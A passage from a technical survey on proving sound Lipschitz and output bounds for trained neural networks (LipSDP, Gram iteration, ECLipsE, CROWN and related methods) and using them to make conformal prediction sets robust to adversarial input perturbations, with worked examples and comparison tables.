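With two inputs, a grid of 100 points per axis needs 10,000 evaluations. With 784 inputs, it needs 100⁷⁸⁴. Random sampling avoids the grid but often misses small regions. Suppose a network with d inputs is steep only inside a ball with half the radius of the ball of possible inputs. The steep ball then fills (1/2)^d of the volume, which is a quarter for d = 2 and about 10⁻²³⁶ for d = 784. Even if the steep ball had 99% of the radius, only about one in 2,600 random points would land in it for d = 784. For the photograph, it would fill about 10⁻⁶⁵⁷ of the volume, so random points would practically never land in it.

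This argument applies to regions that are narrow in every direction. A steep band that is thin in one direction but extends across the whole input space can be easy for a sampler to hit. The graph-puzzle network does have regions that are narrow in every direction, because it is non-zero only where all k inputs are within 1/8 of the right numbers. If k = 10 and each input ranges from 0 to 500, the region around each solution occupies less than 10⁻³² of the input space. A sampler would almost certainly estimate the Lipschitz constant as zero.

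### Converting from one norm to another

The dimension also matters when the bound and the perturbation budget use different norms. Suppose the attacker may change every colour value of the photograph by up to 4/255, an ℓ∞ budget, but the defender has an ℓ2 bound. The smallest ℓ2 ball that contains all the permitted changes has radius √d · 4/255. Since √d is about 388, the radius is about 6.1, roughly 24 times the ℓ2 budget of 0.25 that was enough to push coverage below its target on ImageNet.

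An ℓ2 ball of radius 6.1 also contains changes that the attacker may not make, such as turning 37 colour values from 0 to full brightness, because the ℓ∞ budget limits every value to a change of about 1/64. The correction must cover these changes too. With L_n = 1 and L_s = 2.5, it would be about 15 on a score that cannot exceed 1, so every label would enter every set.

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) states the conversion for general ℓp norms. For one output, an ℓ2 constant of L guarantees only an ℓ∞ constant of √d · L. Whether this bound is loose depends on the gradient. If all the gradient's entries have the same size, the conversion is exact. If the output depends on a single colour value, the true constants in both norms are equal, so the converted constant is √d = 388 times too large.

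Bounding every layer in the ℓ∞ norm avoids converting from the ℓ2 norm but may give a looser bound. The ℓ∞ constant of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. For example, a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix preserves ℓ2 lengths if its rows are mutually perpendicular and every entry is 1/32 or −1/32. Its ℓ2 constant is then 1, but its ℓ∞ constant is 32. For five such layers, the product of the ℓ∞ constants is about 34 million, while multiplying the ℓ2 constants and converting once at the input gives 32.

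### Attention layers

Transformers, which process text and increasingly images, contain self-attention layers, which have no global Lipschitz bound, not even a loose one. The input of a self-attention layer is a sequence of vectors called tokens, for example one per word or image patch. For each token, the layer outputs a weighted average over all tokens. To compute the weights, the standard version multiplies the tokens by learned matrices, takes the dot products between this token and the others, and applies a softmax.

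*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded. An example with three single-number tokens, 0, s and −s, and all learned factors equal to 1 shows why. The first token's dot product with every token is 0, so the attention weights are equal and its output is the average, 0. If the first token increases slightly, its dot product with s rises and its dot product with −s falls, so its output moves towards s. The slope of the output at 0 is the variance of the three numbers plus 1/3, or (2s² + 1)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. At s = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 changes its output by about 5.8. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no finite constant bounds the slope for all inputs.

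The Lipschitz constant becomes finite again when inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice because the set of possible inputs is finite. A constant does then exist, but a robust prediction set also needs it to be small. Luo and colleagues report a bound by Castin and others that grows roughly with R²√N for N tokens in a ball of radius R. With 196 tokens, R = 10 and all weight factors equal to 1, the bound is about 4,900 for a single layer. Pixel values have a known range, but for deeper layers the defender has to derive R from the earlier layers, and overestimating R by a factor of two makes the bound four times larger. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) suggests controlling how fast attention can change by adjusting the size of the input domain.

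Kim and colleagues change the attention layer instead. In their L2 attention, the weights depend on the negative squared distance between tokens rather than the dot product, so a distant token gets a weight close to zero and has little effect on the average. They also have to use the same learned matrix for both tokens being compared, because otherwise the constant can still be infinite. Their ℓ2 bound holds for all inputs and grows with √N · log N, where N is the number of tokens. For 196 tokens and attention heads of 64 dimensions, it is about 24 times a product of weight norms. This does not help with transformers already trained with dot-product attention, and the bounds of successive layers still multiply.

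### A loose bound or a steep network

A large bound on L_n can mean that the bound is loose or that the network really is steep. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, Scaman and Virmaux multiplied the layer norms and got a bound of 36 million. With this bound and ε = 0.02, the defender would have to shift each logit by 720,000, while the logits of such classifiers typically differ by tens. A refined calculation lowered the bound to about 5 million, which is still too large to be useful. Scaman and Virmaux thought the true constant was probably much lower, but did not determine how far off their bounds were.

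Distinguishing the two cases also requires a lower bound, such as the steepest slope found at any actual input. In the ten-layer network with two inputs, the grid search showed that the true constant was only a small fraction of the bound. For a ten-layer convolutional network on MNIST, the product was 4.5 million, while a random search found a steepest slope of 108. The true constant lies between the two, and the authors suspect that the search stopped well short of it.

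A better bounding method can tighten a loose bound, but if the network's scores change sharply with the input, even the exact Lipschitz constant gives large prediction sets. The attacks of Gendler and colleagues are evidence of such sharp changes, because an ℓ2 change of 0.125 pushed most true labels on CIFAR-10 out of their prediction sets. If a change of that size raises a score by 0.5, the score's Lipschitz constant is at least 4, so no valid bound can be lower.

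Reducing the true constant requires changing the network's weights. Fazlyab and colleagues compared ordinary and robust training on small MNIST networks and found that two robust training procedures significantly lowered their semidefinite bounds. Because these bounds nearly matched the true constant, the drop is good evidence that the true constant fell too.

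## How can a sound bound be computed for a network that is already trained?

Training fixes a network's true Lipschitz constant, so the defender can only try to prove a smaller upper bound L_n on it. Proofs that improve on the product of layer norms use more facts about the activation functions.

The methods are easy to compare on two tiny networks without biases. Network A computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. Its weight matrices are the column (1, −1) and the row (1, 1), each with norm √2. Network B is the two-input example from earlier, with W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10). Both have a true Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product of norms is 2 for A and 100 for B.

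### The product of spectral norms

The power method (power iteration) can stall long before its estimate reaches the layer's norm. Suppose a matrix has singular values 10 and 9, and the starting vector's component along the first singular vector is only 1% of its component along the second. The estimate starts at 9.00 and is 9.01 after ten steps, 9.33 after twenty and 10.00 after forty. A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.1% would stop at once and report 9.00. The same error in each of 20 layers would make the product about eight times too small, and it would no longer be a proven bound.

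For convolutions, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) points to two alternatives, tensor norm bounds and Gram iteration. Gram iteration repeatedly squares MᵀM and takes the Frobenius norm of the result (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which is never smaller than the result's largest singular value. After t squarings, the 2^(t+1)-th root of this Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the norm of M, and it converges to that norm as t grows. If M has 1,024 non-zero singular values, the bound is at most 5.6% too high after five squarings and 0.2% after ten.

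For a convolution, the calculation has to use the norm of the whole layer, not the norm of the filter weights, which can be much smaller. It also has to use the network's own image size and edge treatment. For example, a single 3 by 3 filter whose nine weights are all 1 has norm 3 when written as a row of nine numbers. But neighbouring outputs share most of their pixels, so the layer can amplify a uniform change in the image almost ninefold. On a 28 by 28 image with zeros added around the edge, the layer's norm is 8.93.

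### LipSDP: using the slope of the activation function

The product of norms uses only the fact that an activation function never enlarges a change. ReLU and tanh also never reverse a change, because their slopes lie between 0 and 1. In network A, raising x raises the input of one neuron and lowers the input of the other, so their outputs cannot both rise.

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, turns the slope limits into an inequality. Compare two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δa be the resulting change in a neuron's input and Δz the change in its output. A slope between 0 and 1 means that Δz lies between 0 and Δa, so

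Δz · (Δa − Δz) ≥ 0.

If the slope lies between α and β instead, the inequality becomes (Δz − α·Δa)(β·Δa − Δz) ≥ 0. Fazlyab and colleagues use β = 1 for the sigmoid, but β = 1/4, the exact constant that Luo and colleagues give, is also valid and makes the constraint stricter.

In a network with one hidden layer, changing the input by Δx changes the hidden layer's pre-activations by Δa = W₁Δx and the output by W₂Δz, where Δz is the change in the hidden activations. The goal is to find the smallest ρ for which ‖W₂Δz‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² holds for every pair of inputs, since √ρ is then a Lipschitz bound.

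1. Give each neuron i a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, multiply its inequality by 2λᵢ, and add up the results. The sum is never negative for changes that the network can produce.
2. Choose ρ and the multipliers so that, for all vectors Δx and Δz,

   ‖W₂Δz‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2 · Σ λᵢ Δzᵢ (Δaᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≤ 0.

3. For changes that the network can produce, the last term is at least zero, so ‖W₂Δz‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² must be at most zero.

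The condition in step 2 is a matrix inequality. With T = diag(λ₁, …, λₙ) and a semicolon between the two rows of blocks, it reads

[ −ρI, W₁ᵀT ; TW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ] ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Minimising ρ under such a condition is a semidefinite program (SDP), which standard software solves in polynomial time. The biases cancel when two inputs are compared, so they do not appear. To bound a single logit, the defender replaces W₂ with the row for that logit.

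Network A is small enough to solve by hand. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 and ρ = 1, the left side of step 2 is

(Δz₁ + Δz₂)² − Δx² + 2Δz₁(Δx − Δz₁) + 2Δz₂(−Δx − Δz₂) = −(Δx − Δz₁ + Δz₂)².

A negative square is never positive, so the condition holds and LipSDP proves a bound of 1, the exact constant.

### What the multipliers do

A multiplier reflects how much a change in one neuron's output matters to the network's output. In network B, the first neuron receives a change multiplied by 10 and passes on a tenth of it, while the second receives a tenth of the change and passes it on multiplied by 10. For a neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v, the condition requires ρ ≥ λ²w²/(2λ − v²). The right-hand side is smallest at λ = v², where it equals v²w². The best multipliers are therefore 0.01 and 100, the smallest ρ is 1 for both neurons, and the bound is again exact.

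If both neurons must share one multiplier, the second neuron requires it to exceed 50, and a multiplier that large greatly increases the bound needed to satisfy the first neuron's condition. The best shared multiplier is 50.005, which gives a bound of 50.005. Fazlyab and colleagues offer LipSDP-Neuron, with one multiplier per neuron, and the faster LipSDP-Layer, with one per layer.

They also proposed LipSDP-Network, which adds constraints on pairs of neurons through off-diagonal entries of T. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, note that allowing these entries was an error and that only a diagonal T is valid. The pair constraints fail, for example, on the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Both neurons receive the same input change Δx, so the pair constraint would require their outputs to change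 equally. The program could then return a bound arbitrarily close to zero, although the function rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1.

LipSDP with diagonal multipliers is sound but not always exact. For example, the function g(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x) has slope 1 below 0 and above 1, and is flat in between. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but LipSDP gives 2 because its matrix inequality omits the biases, which keep the two neurons from being active at the same time.

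In the original paper, Fazlyab and colleagues compare their bounds with the norm of the product of all weight matrices, which they describe as a lower bound on the true constant. For g, however, this norm is 2, twice the true constant. The norm is a valid lower bound on what LipSDP can return, so a close match shows that better multipliers would not help much. But for ReLU networks, a close match does not prove that the bound is close to the true constant.

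Run time is the main obstacle. For one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 735 seconds with 3,000. For a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into pieces of five layers, bounded each piece and multiplied the results. This took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer, but each split reintroduces some of the looseness of the norm product. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) adds that splitting between layers does not help when a single layer is too wide.

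### Polynomial optimisation

LiPopt, the method of Latorre and colleagues, bounds the norm of the network's gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient is a polynomial in the network's weights and the slopes sᵢ of its activation functions. The largest gradient norm when each slope can take any value from 0 to 1 is a sound bound.

This approach suits ℓ∞ budgets, which LipSDP can handle only by converting its ℓ2 bound. For these budgets, LiPopt adds a variable tⱼ between −1 and 1 for each input and maximises the sum of each tⱼ times the slope along its input. The maximum over the tⱼ is the sum of absolute slopes, which is the quantity the defender needs. According to *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs*, an earlier SDP for the ℓ∞ constant of networks with one hidden layer is a special case of LiPopt.

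The remaining task is to prove that a polynomial never exceeds some number. Take f(x) = ReLU(3h − 1) − 2h, where h = ReLU(x). Adding the constants of the two paths gives a bound of 3 + 2 = 5. The slope of f is s₁(3s₂ − 2), and two identities limit it:

1 − s₁(3s₂ − 2) = (1 − s₁) + 3s₁(1 − s₂)

2 + s₁(3s₂ − 2) = 2(1 − s₁) + 3s₁s₂

Both right sides are sums of products of non-negative factors, so they cannot be negative. The slope therefore lies between −2 and 1, and the Lipschitz constant is at most 2, which is the true value. Linear programming can find the coefficients in such identities. Allowing products of more factors can tighten the bound but greatly increases the number of unknowns, which is why even the programs for one hidden layer on MNIST had millions of variables.

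LiPopt still allows combinations of slopes that no input produces. A semialgebraic formulation removes them by describing ReLU with polynomial constraints. If a neuron has input a and slope s, then s(1 − s) = 0 forces the slope to be 0 or 1, and (2s − 1) · a ≥ 0 forces it to be 1 when a is positive and 0 when a is negative. The biases now matter because they are part of a. In the function g above, both neurons can be active only if x − 1 ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, and adding these gives −1 ≥ 0, which is impossible. The slope of g is therefore at most 1, where LipSDP could prove only 2. A hierarchy of increasingly large semidefinite programs searches for proofs of this kind, and extra polynomial constraints can confine x to a region around one input. These programs are so large that the approach is limited to small networks.

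### Splitting the problem by layer

For a deep network, the LipSDP matrix has one block of rows per layer, and nearly all of its entries are zero because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern to replace the large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, without losing accuracy.

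Pauli and colleagues derive a layer-by-layer version by treating the network as a system that evolves over time, with one layer per time step. After layer k, they measure a change Δ by the quantity ΔᵀX_kΔ, where X_k is a matrix that the program chooses. At the input X₀ = ρI, so the quantity is ρ‖Δx‖². At the output the matrix is I, so the quantity is the squared change in the logits. If it never rises from one layer to the next, the squared change in the logits is at most ρ‖Δx‖². For a layer with weights W followed by an activation function, the condition is

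[ X_(k−1), −WᵀΛ ; −ΛW, 2Λ − X_k ] ⪰ 0,

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of that layer's multipliers and ⪰ 0 means that there are no negative eigenvalues. Pauli and colleagues prove that for fully connected networks this gives exactly the LipSDP bound.

The matrices X_k carry information about direction from layer to layer. In network B, the best X₁ is diag(0.01, 100), which reflects that the second layer gives the first coordinate almost no weight and amplifies the second. If every X_k had to be a multiple of the identity, all directions would count equally and the best possible bound would be the norm product. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) also arrives at the norm product, by splitting the problem into fully independent programs for each layer. It then uses random projections to speed these up 10 to 50 times, but the resulting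 bound holds only with high probability, so it is not strictly sound.

Splitting the constraint into smaller ones can slow the computation, because each split adds a new matrix of unknowns. In experiments by Pauli and colleagues, the single large constraint was faster for networks of up to eight layers. For 32 layers of 32 neurons, eight groups of four layers were fastest, and every grouping gave the same bound.

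The same scheme extends to activation functions that LipSDP does not cover. GroupSort, for example, sorts the values within small groups of neurons, so each output depends on all the inputs in its group. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) derives constraints for such functions and reduces them to one small condition per layer.

### Convolutions as moving systems

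LipSDP has to treat a convolution as a full weight matrix, which has 3,136 rows for a layer with 16 channels on a 14 by 14 image. When Pauli and colleagues tried LipSDP on convolutional networks with images of this size, it ran out of memory on all but the smallest network, which had two layers of eight channels.

GLipSDP treats a convolution as a system that moves across the image and stores the few nearby values it still needs. The same rule applies at every pixel, so an inequality for one step can be summed over all steps to cover the whole image. For a 3 by 3 filter with 16 input and 16 output channels, the matrix in this inequality has 96 rows, regardless of image size.

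The bound is still sound with the smaller matrix, but it can be looser. GLipSDP measures changes the same way at every pixel, even though pixels near the edge have less influence on the output. It also treats the image as part of an infinite grid, so it counts outputs beyond the edge that the real network discards.

GLipSDP also handles residual blocks. It places the skip connection and the inner layers in one constraint rather than adding 1 to the inner layers' Lipschitz constant, so it can account for changes in their outputs that partly cancel.

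### Saving memory

Standard SDP software uses interior-point methods, which need a great deal of memory. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, avoid them by moving the matrix constraint into the objective. If the constraint is C ⪯ 0 and the objective is ζ, they minimise

ζ + p · max(0, largest eigenvalue of C).

When the penalty p is large enough, violating the constraint cannot lower the minimum, so the minimum is the same as for LipSDP. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, setting p to 2 plus the sum of the squared row lengths of W₁ is provably sufficient. Ordinary deep learning software can then search for the minimum by gradient steps. The software doesn't need to store C, because the Lanczos algorithm can estimate the largest eigenvalue from products of C with vectors. The search starts from the norm product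 and can stop at any time with a bound at least as good as that product.

Like power iteration, the Lanczos method approaches the largest eigenvalue from below, so its estimate can be too low. In a deep network, p includes the squares of the norm products of earlier layers. If such a product reaches 1,000, p can exceed a million, and an eigenvalue estimate that is 0.000001 too low makes the objective about 1 too low. To prove the bound, the defender must recompute the final eigenvalue with a guaranteed upper bound. Interior-point solutions need a similar final check because they satisfy the constraint only up to rounding error.

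In an example in the code by Wang, Hu and colleagues, the standard solver found a bound of 4.82 in 47 seconds, while the penalty method found a looser bound of 4.98 in 10 seconds. The example used an MNIST network with 203,530 parameters, which matches one hidden layer of 256 neurons.

The same paper reports bounds for ImageNet networks, where earlier work had to rely on the norm product. These appear to be the largest networks with a reported sound bound tighter than that product, provided that the final eigenvalue is computed safely. Later work has not replaced these methods. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) still builds on LipSDP, its penalty form and a layer-by-layer method called ECLipsE, and names the full SDP's growth with the total number of neurons as its main limitation.

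### Bounds without an optimiser

*ECLipsE* (2024) works through the network from the input to the output and settles each layer's multipliers before moving on. One version solves a small SDP for each layer. The other, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces it with a formula. In the notation of Syed and Hu, it starts with M₁ = I and computes for each layer

Γ_k = W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ,

Λ_k = (c / σ_max(Γ_k)) · I with c = 1,

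M_(k+1) = 2Λ_k − Λ_k Γ_k Λ_k,

where σ_max is the largest singular value. The Lipschitz bound is the square root of σ_max(Γ) at the last weight matrix.

A diagonal Λ_k gives a sound bound whenever Λ_k⁻¹ − Γ_k/2 has only positive eigenvalues. Syed and Hu derive four families of closed-form bounds by choosing Λ_k in different ways. ECLipsE-SN allows any c between 0 and 2. ECLipsE-GC gives each neuron its own multiplier, c divided by the sum of the absolute values in its row of Γ_k, which also avoids computing a singular value. ECLipsE-GCS rescales the rows first, and ECLipsE-Shift handles the diagonal of Γ_k separately. All of these bounds are sound, so the defender can compute them all and keep the smallest. Underestimating an intermediate norm is also less dangerous here than in the norm product. With c = 1, Λ_k remains valid as long as the estimate is more than half of the true σ_max, and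 only the norm at the last layer needs an upper bound.

LipLT, another fast method, splits each activation function into a linear part and a remainder. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, a ReLU network with one hidden layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖. The table gives the bounds from all of these methods for networks A and B (author's calculation).

| Method | Network A | Network B |
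|---|---|---|
| True constant | 1 | 1 |
| Norm product | 2 | 100 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.41 | 70.7 |
| ECLipsE-GC, c = 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| LipLT | 1 | 50.5 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 1 | 50.0 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 1 | 1 |

For network A, ECLipsE-SN gives √(2/c), so the bound approaches the exact constant as c approaches 2. But no value of c is best for every network, because the best multipliers in one layer depend on the weights of later layers. Syed and Hu found that c = 1.3 improved the bound on small MNIST networks and made it worse on deep random ones.

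The new bounds were modestly tighter than those from ECLipsE-Fast. For an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons, the best new bound was 17.3, compared with 18.8 for ECLipsE-Fast. For a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, it was 67.6, compared with 74.6. ECLipsE-GC was also faster than ECLipsE-Fast, so it is a sensible first method to try after the norm product.

### How tight the bounds are in practice

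Pauli and colleagues compare their bounds with the norm product and an empirical lower bound, so their results show how loose the bounds still are. They trained the networks with weight decay, which keeps the weights and therefore the Lipschitz constants small, and ran everything on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. The second-to-last column divides the proven bound by the lower bound.

| Network | Method | Bound | Norm product | Lower bound | Ratio | Time |
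|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 18 layers, residual, fully connected, 64 neurons per layer | GLipSDP | 13.6 | 26.0 | 13.3 | 1.02 | 229 s |
| MNIST, 18 layers, residual, convolutional, 16 channels | GLipSDP | 101 | 343 | 15.3 | 6.6 | 89 s |
| MNIST, 4 convolutional and 3 dense layers | GLipSDP, in pieces | 22.2 | 55.2 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.0 h |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional and 2 dense layers | GLipSDP, in pieces | 1,273 | 2,057 | 31.1 | 41 | 7.5 h |
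| CIFAR-10, same network | LipLT | 787 | 2,057 | 31.1 | 25 | not compared |

The method clearly did best on the fully connected residual network, where its bound is within about 2% of the lower bound and so can hardly be improved. Bounding each residual block separately and multiplying the results gave 24.4, almost as loose as the norm product, so nearly all the improvement came from bounding the blocks together.

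The results for convolutional networks are much weaker. On the CIFAR-10 network, GLipSDP ran out of memory unless Pauli and colleagues split the network into pieces, and after seven and a half hours its bound was looser than LipLT's. The true constant lies between 31.1 and 787, so the ratio of those two numbers, about 25, may overstate how loose the upper bound is.

To see what these numbers mean for prediction sets, insert them into the correction L_n · L_s · ε. The following arithmetic is the author's own. It uses the sigmoid score at temperature T = 1, so L_s = 0.25, and assumes pixel values between 0 and 1. For the fully connected MNIST network and an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the correction is

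13.6 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.34.

A threshold of 0.5 would rise to 0.84, and the set would exclude labels with scores above that. With the norm product of 26.0, the correction would be 0.65, which would raise the threshold to 1.15 and include every label. The tighter bound therefore gives a set that could be useful, but only for very small perturbations. An ℓ2 change of 0.1, spread evenly over the 784 pixels, is slightly less than one brightness step per pixel.

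With the ℓ2 budget of 0.125 used in the attacks of Gendler and colleagues, the LipLT bound for the CIFAR-10 network gives a correction of 24.6 on a score that cannot exceed 1. The exact Lipschitz constant is at least 31.1, so even using it would give a correction of at least 0.97. Shifting the logits directly would still lower the cut-off by at least 3.9.

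## When is a bound around each input better than one global constant?

A global Lipschitz constant has to hold at the steepest point of the whole input space, even if no real input is near it. A robust prediction set depends only on how much the score can change within distance ε of one input. If ε is small, most ReLU neurons stay either active or inactive within that distance, so the network is much closer to linear there than overall.

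### Neurons that cannot switch

A first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b receives the input w·x + b. An attacker can change this number by at most ε times the ℓ2 length of w under an ℓ2 budget, or ε times the sum of the absolute weights under an ℓ∞ budget. If w·x + b is further from zero than this limit, the neuron cannot switch anywhere in the ball of radius ε around x and is called fixed, while the remaining neurons are called unstable. If 95 of a layer's 100 neurons are fixed in a ball, at most 2⁵ = 32 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible activation patterns can occur there.

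The following network has one input and two neurons:

f(x) = 5·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 2).

The slope of f is 0 below x = 0, 5 between 0 and 2, and 1 above 2, so its global Lipschitz constant is 5. The product of the layer norms gives a looser bound of about 9.1. Around x = 4 with ε = 1, both neurons are active throughout the ball, f(x) equals x + 8, and the local constant is 1. If ε rises above 2, the ball includes points below x = 2, and the local constant jumps to 5. Local bounds therefore help most when ε is smaller than the distance from the input to the points where important neurons switch on or off.

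### Bounding the output directly

A defender can also use a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network, to bound the network's output over the ball without a Lipschitz constant. Complete verifiers find the exact range, but *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that the computation they need grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. Incomplete verifiers are faster, and their range contains every possible output but may be wider than necessary.

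The simplest incomplete method, interval bound propagation, tracks a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a layer with weights W and bias b. If the incoming values have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the outgoing ones have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The method then applies an increasing activation function, such as ReLU, to both limits. This takes little more computation than running the network twice, but it treats the neurons as if they varied independently. Around x = 4, ReLU(x) lies between 3 and 5 and ReLU(x − 2) between 1 and 3, so the interval method gives f a range from 3 to 21. The true range is 11 to 13, because the two neurons rise and fall together.

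CROWN, a widely used verifier, keeps track of such connections by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of constants.

1. It finds limits l and u on the input z of each neuron over the ball, one layer at a time.
2. A fixed neuron is already linear, since its output is either z or 0. For an unstable neuron, the line u(z − l)/(u − l) lies on or above ReLU(z) for every z between l and u. Any line a·z with a between 0 and 1 lies on or below it.
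3. Starting from a logit, CROWN replaces each neuron by one of its lines and works backwards to the input. For an upper bound on the logit, it uses the upper line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative.
4. The result is a linear function of the input. Its maximum over the ball is its value at the centre plus ε times the norm of its coefficients, as for a first-layer neuron.

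CROWN usually sets the slope a of the lower line to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise. A refinement, α-CROWN, searches for the slopes that give the tightest final bound. The table compares these methods on the two-neuron network with ε = 1 (author's calculation).

| Method | Range of f around x = 4 | Range of f around x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 11 to 13 | 5 to 11 |
| Global constant, 5 | 7 to 17 | 5 to 15 |
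| Exact local constant (1 and 5) | 11 to 13 | 5 to 15 |
| Intervals | 3 to 21 | 1 to 15 |
| CROWN | 11 to 13 | 5 to 15 |
| α-CROWN | 11 to 13 | 5 to 11 |

Around x = 2 the second neuron is unstable, and even the exact local Lipschitz constant gives an output range that is too wide. The output is 10 at the centre and can fall by 5 but rise by only 1. A Lipschitz constant gives the same bound in both directions, so it has to allow for a rise of at least 5. Bounding the output range directly gives separate limits for the fall and the rise. This matters for conformal prediction because a conservative score depends only on how far a label's logit or probability can rise.

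### Bounding the slope over the same ball

Some defenders still want a local constant, for example because a constant that holds on a ball also holds for every smaller perturbation budget. In the two-neuron network, the slope is 5s₁ − 4s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two ReLUs. Around x = 2, s₁ = 1 and s₂ can be anything from 0 to 1, so the slope lies between 1 and 5. LipSDP ignores the biases, so it cannot use the fact that s₁ is fixed here.

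*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends this calculation to deep networks with ℓ∞ budgets. The method bounds the Jacobian, the matrix of each output's slope with respect to each input. At a ReLU's kink, where the slope is undefined, it allows every value from 0 to 1.

The method first runs linear bound propagation forwards to find the fixed neurons. It then builds the Jacobian backwards from the last weight matrix, multiplying at each layer by the ReLU slopes and the weights. A fixed neuron has a ReLU slope of 0 or 1, so the multiplication is exact. For an unstable neuron, the product of the incoming slope J and the ReLU slope lies anywhere between 0 and J. If J can range from −1.5 to 1.5, the earlier RecurJac method bounds this product by the constants −1.5 and 1.5. Shi and colleagues instead use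 the lines 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75, which form a band half as wide, and prove that no other pair of lines is tighter.

Branch and bound can tighten the bound further. The program picks an unstable neuron, computes one bound with the neuron active and another with it inactive, and keeps the larger of the two. Each split removes one source of error but doubles the number of cases.

On a small network with 32 neurons per hidden layer, the exact local constant was 12.13 and the method gave a bound of 12.28 without branching. With 64 neurons per layer, the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis did not finish in 1,000 seconds. The next table gives average bounds, also without branching, for the first 100 test images of three data sets.

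| Data set | Layers (convolutional + dense) | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 + 2 | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 + 2 | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 + 2 | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2 + 2 | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4 + 2 | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

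The local bounds are between 15 and about 3,500 times smaller than the norm products, but they are still large. A bound of 18,638 allows a logit to change by 18.6 when every input value moves by 0.001. Adding two convolutional layers to the CIFAR-10 network made the bound 56 times larger, though part of the increase may be because the larger network is actually steeper. Branching reduced the bound from 688 to 397 in a minute of computing for a dense three-layer MNIST network, but only from 5,473 to 5,459 for the convolutional MNIST network.

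### Two ways to put a verifier into conformal prediction

Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction (VRCP), by Jeary and colleagues, uses the output range directly. Its classification score is one minus the softmax output, so an upper bound on the softmax output gives a lower bound on the score, and vice versa. The method has two versions.

VRCP-I applies the verifier at inference, meaning test time:

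1. Calibrate as usual on clean images to get the threshold q.
2. For the input that arrives, compute an upper bound on the softmax output of every label over the ball of radius ε.
3. Subtract each bound from 1 to get the conservative score, and return every label whose conservative score is at most q.

VRCP-C applies it at calibration:

1. For each calibration image, compute a lower bound on the softmax output of the true label over the ball.
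2. Subtract it from 1 to get an upper bound on the worst-case score.
3. Take the usual quantile of these bounds as the threshold q⁺.
4. At test time, compute ordinary scores and return every label whose score is at most q⁺.

In the earlier cat example, with q = 0.55, the attack left only "dog" in the ordinary set. Suppose for VRCP-I that the verifier proves upper bounds of 0.93 for cat, 0.68 for dog and 0.09 for fox around the altered photograph. (The bound for cat must be at least 0.90, the output for the clean photograph, because the ball contains that photograph.) The conservative scores are 0.07, 0.32 and 0.91, so the set is {cat, dog}. For VRCP-C, suppose the worst-case calibration scores raise the threshold to 0.66. The ordinary scores of the altered photograph are 0.60, 0.45 and 0.95, so the set is again {cat, dog}.

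VRCP-I keeps its coverage by the earlier argument for conservative scores, because the ball around the altered input contains the clean input. The proof for VRCP-C uses the ball around the clean test image instead. The true worst-case score of the correct label over that ball is exchangeable with the true worst-case scores of the n calibration images, so it is at most their calibrated quantile with probability at least 1 − α. An attack cannot push the test score above its worst case, and using the verifier's upper bounds for the calibration images can only raise the threshold, so coverage still holds. The defender never has to compute the test image's worst-case score, because only the proof uses it.

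### Why the two versions give different sets

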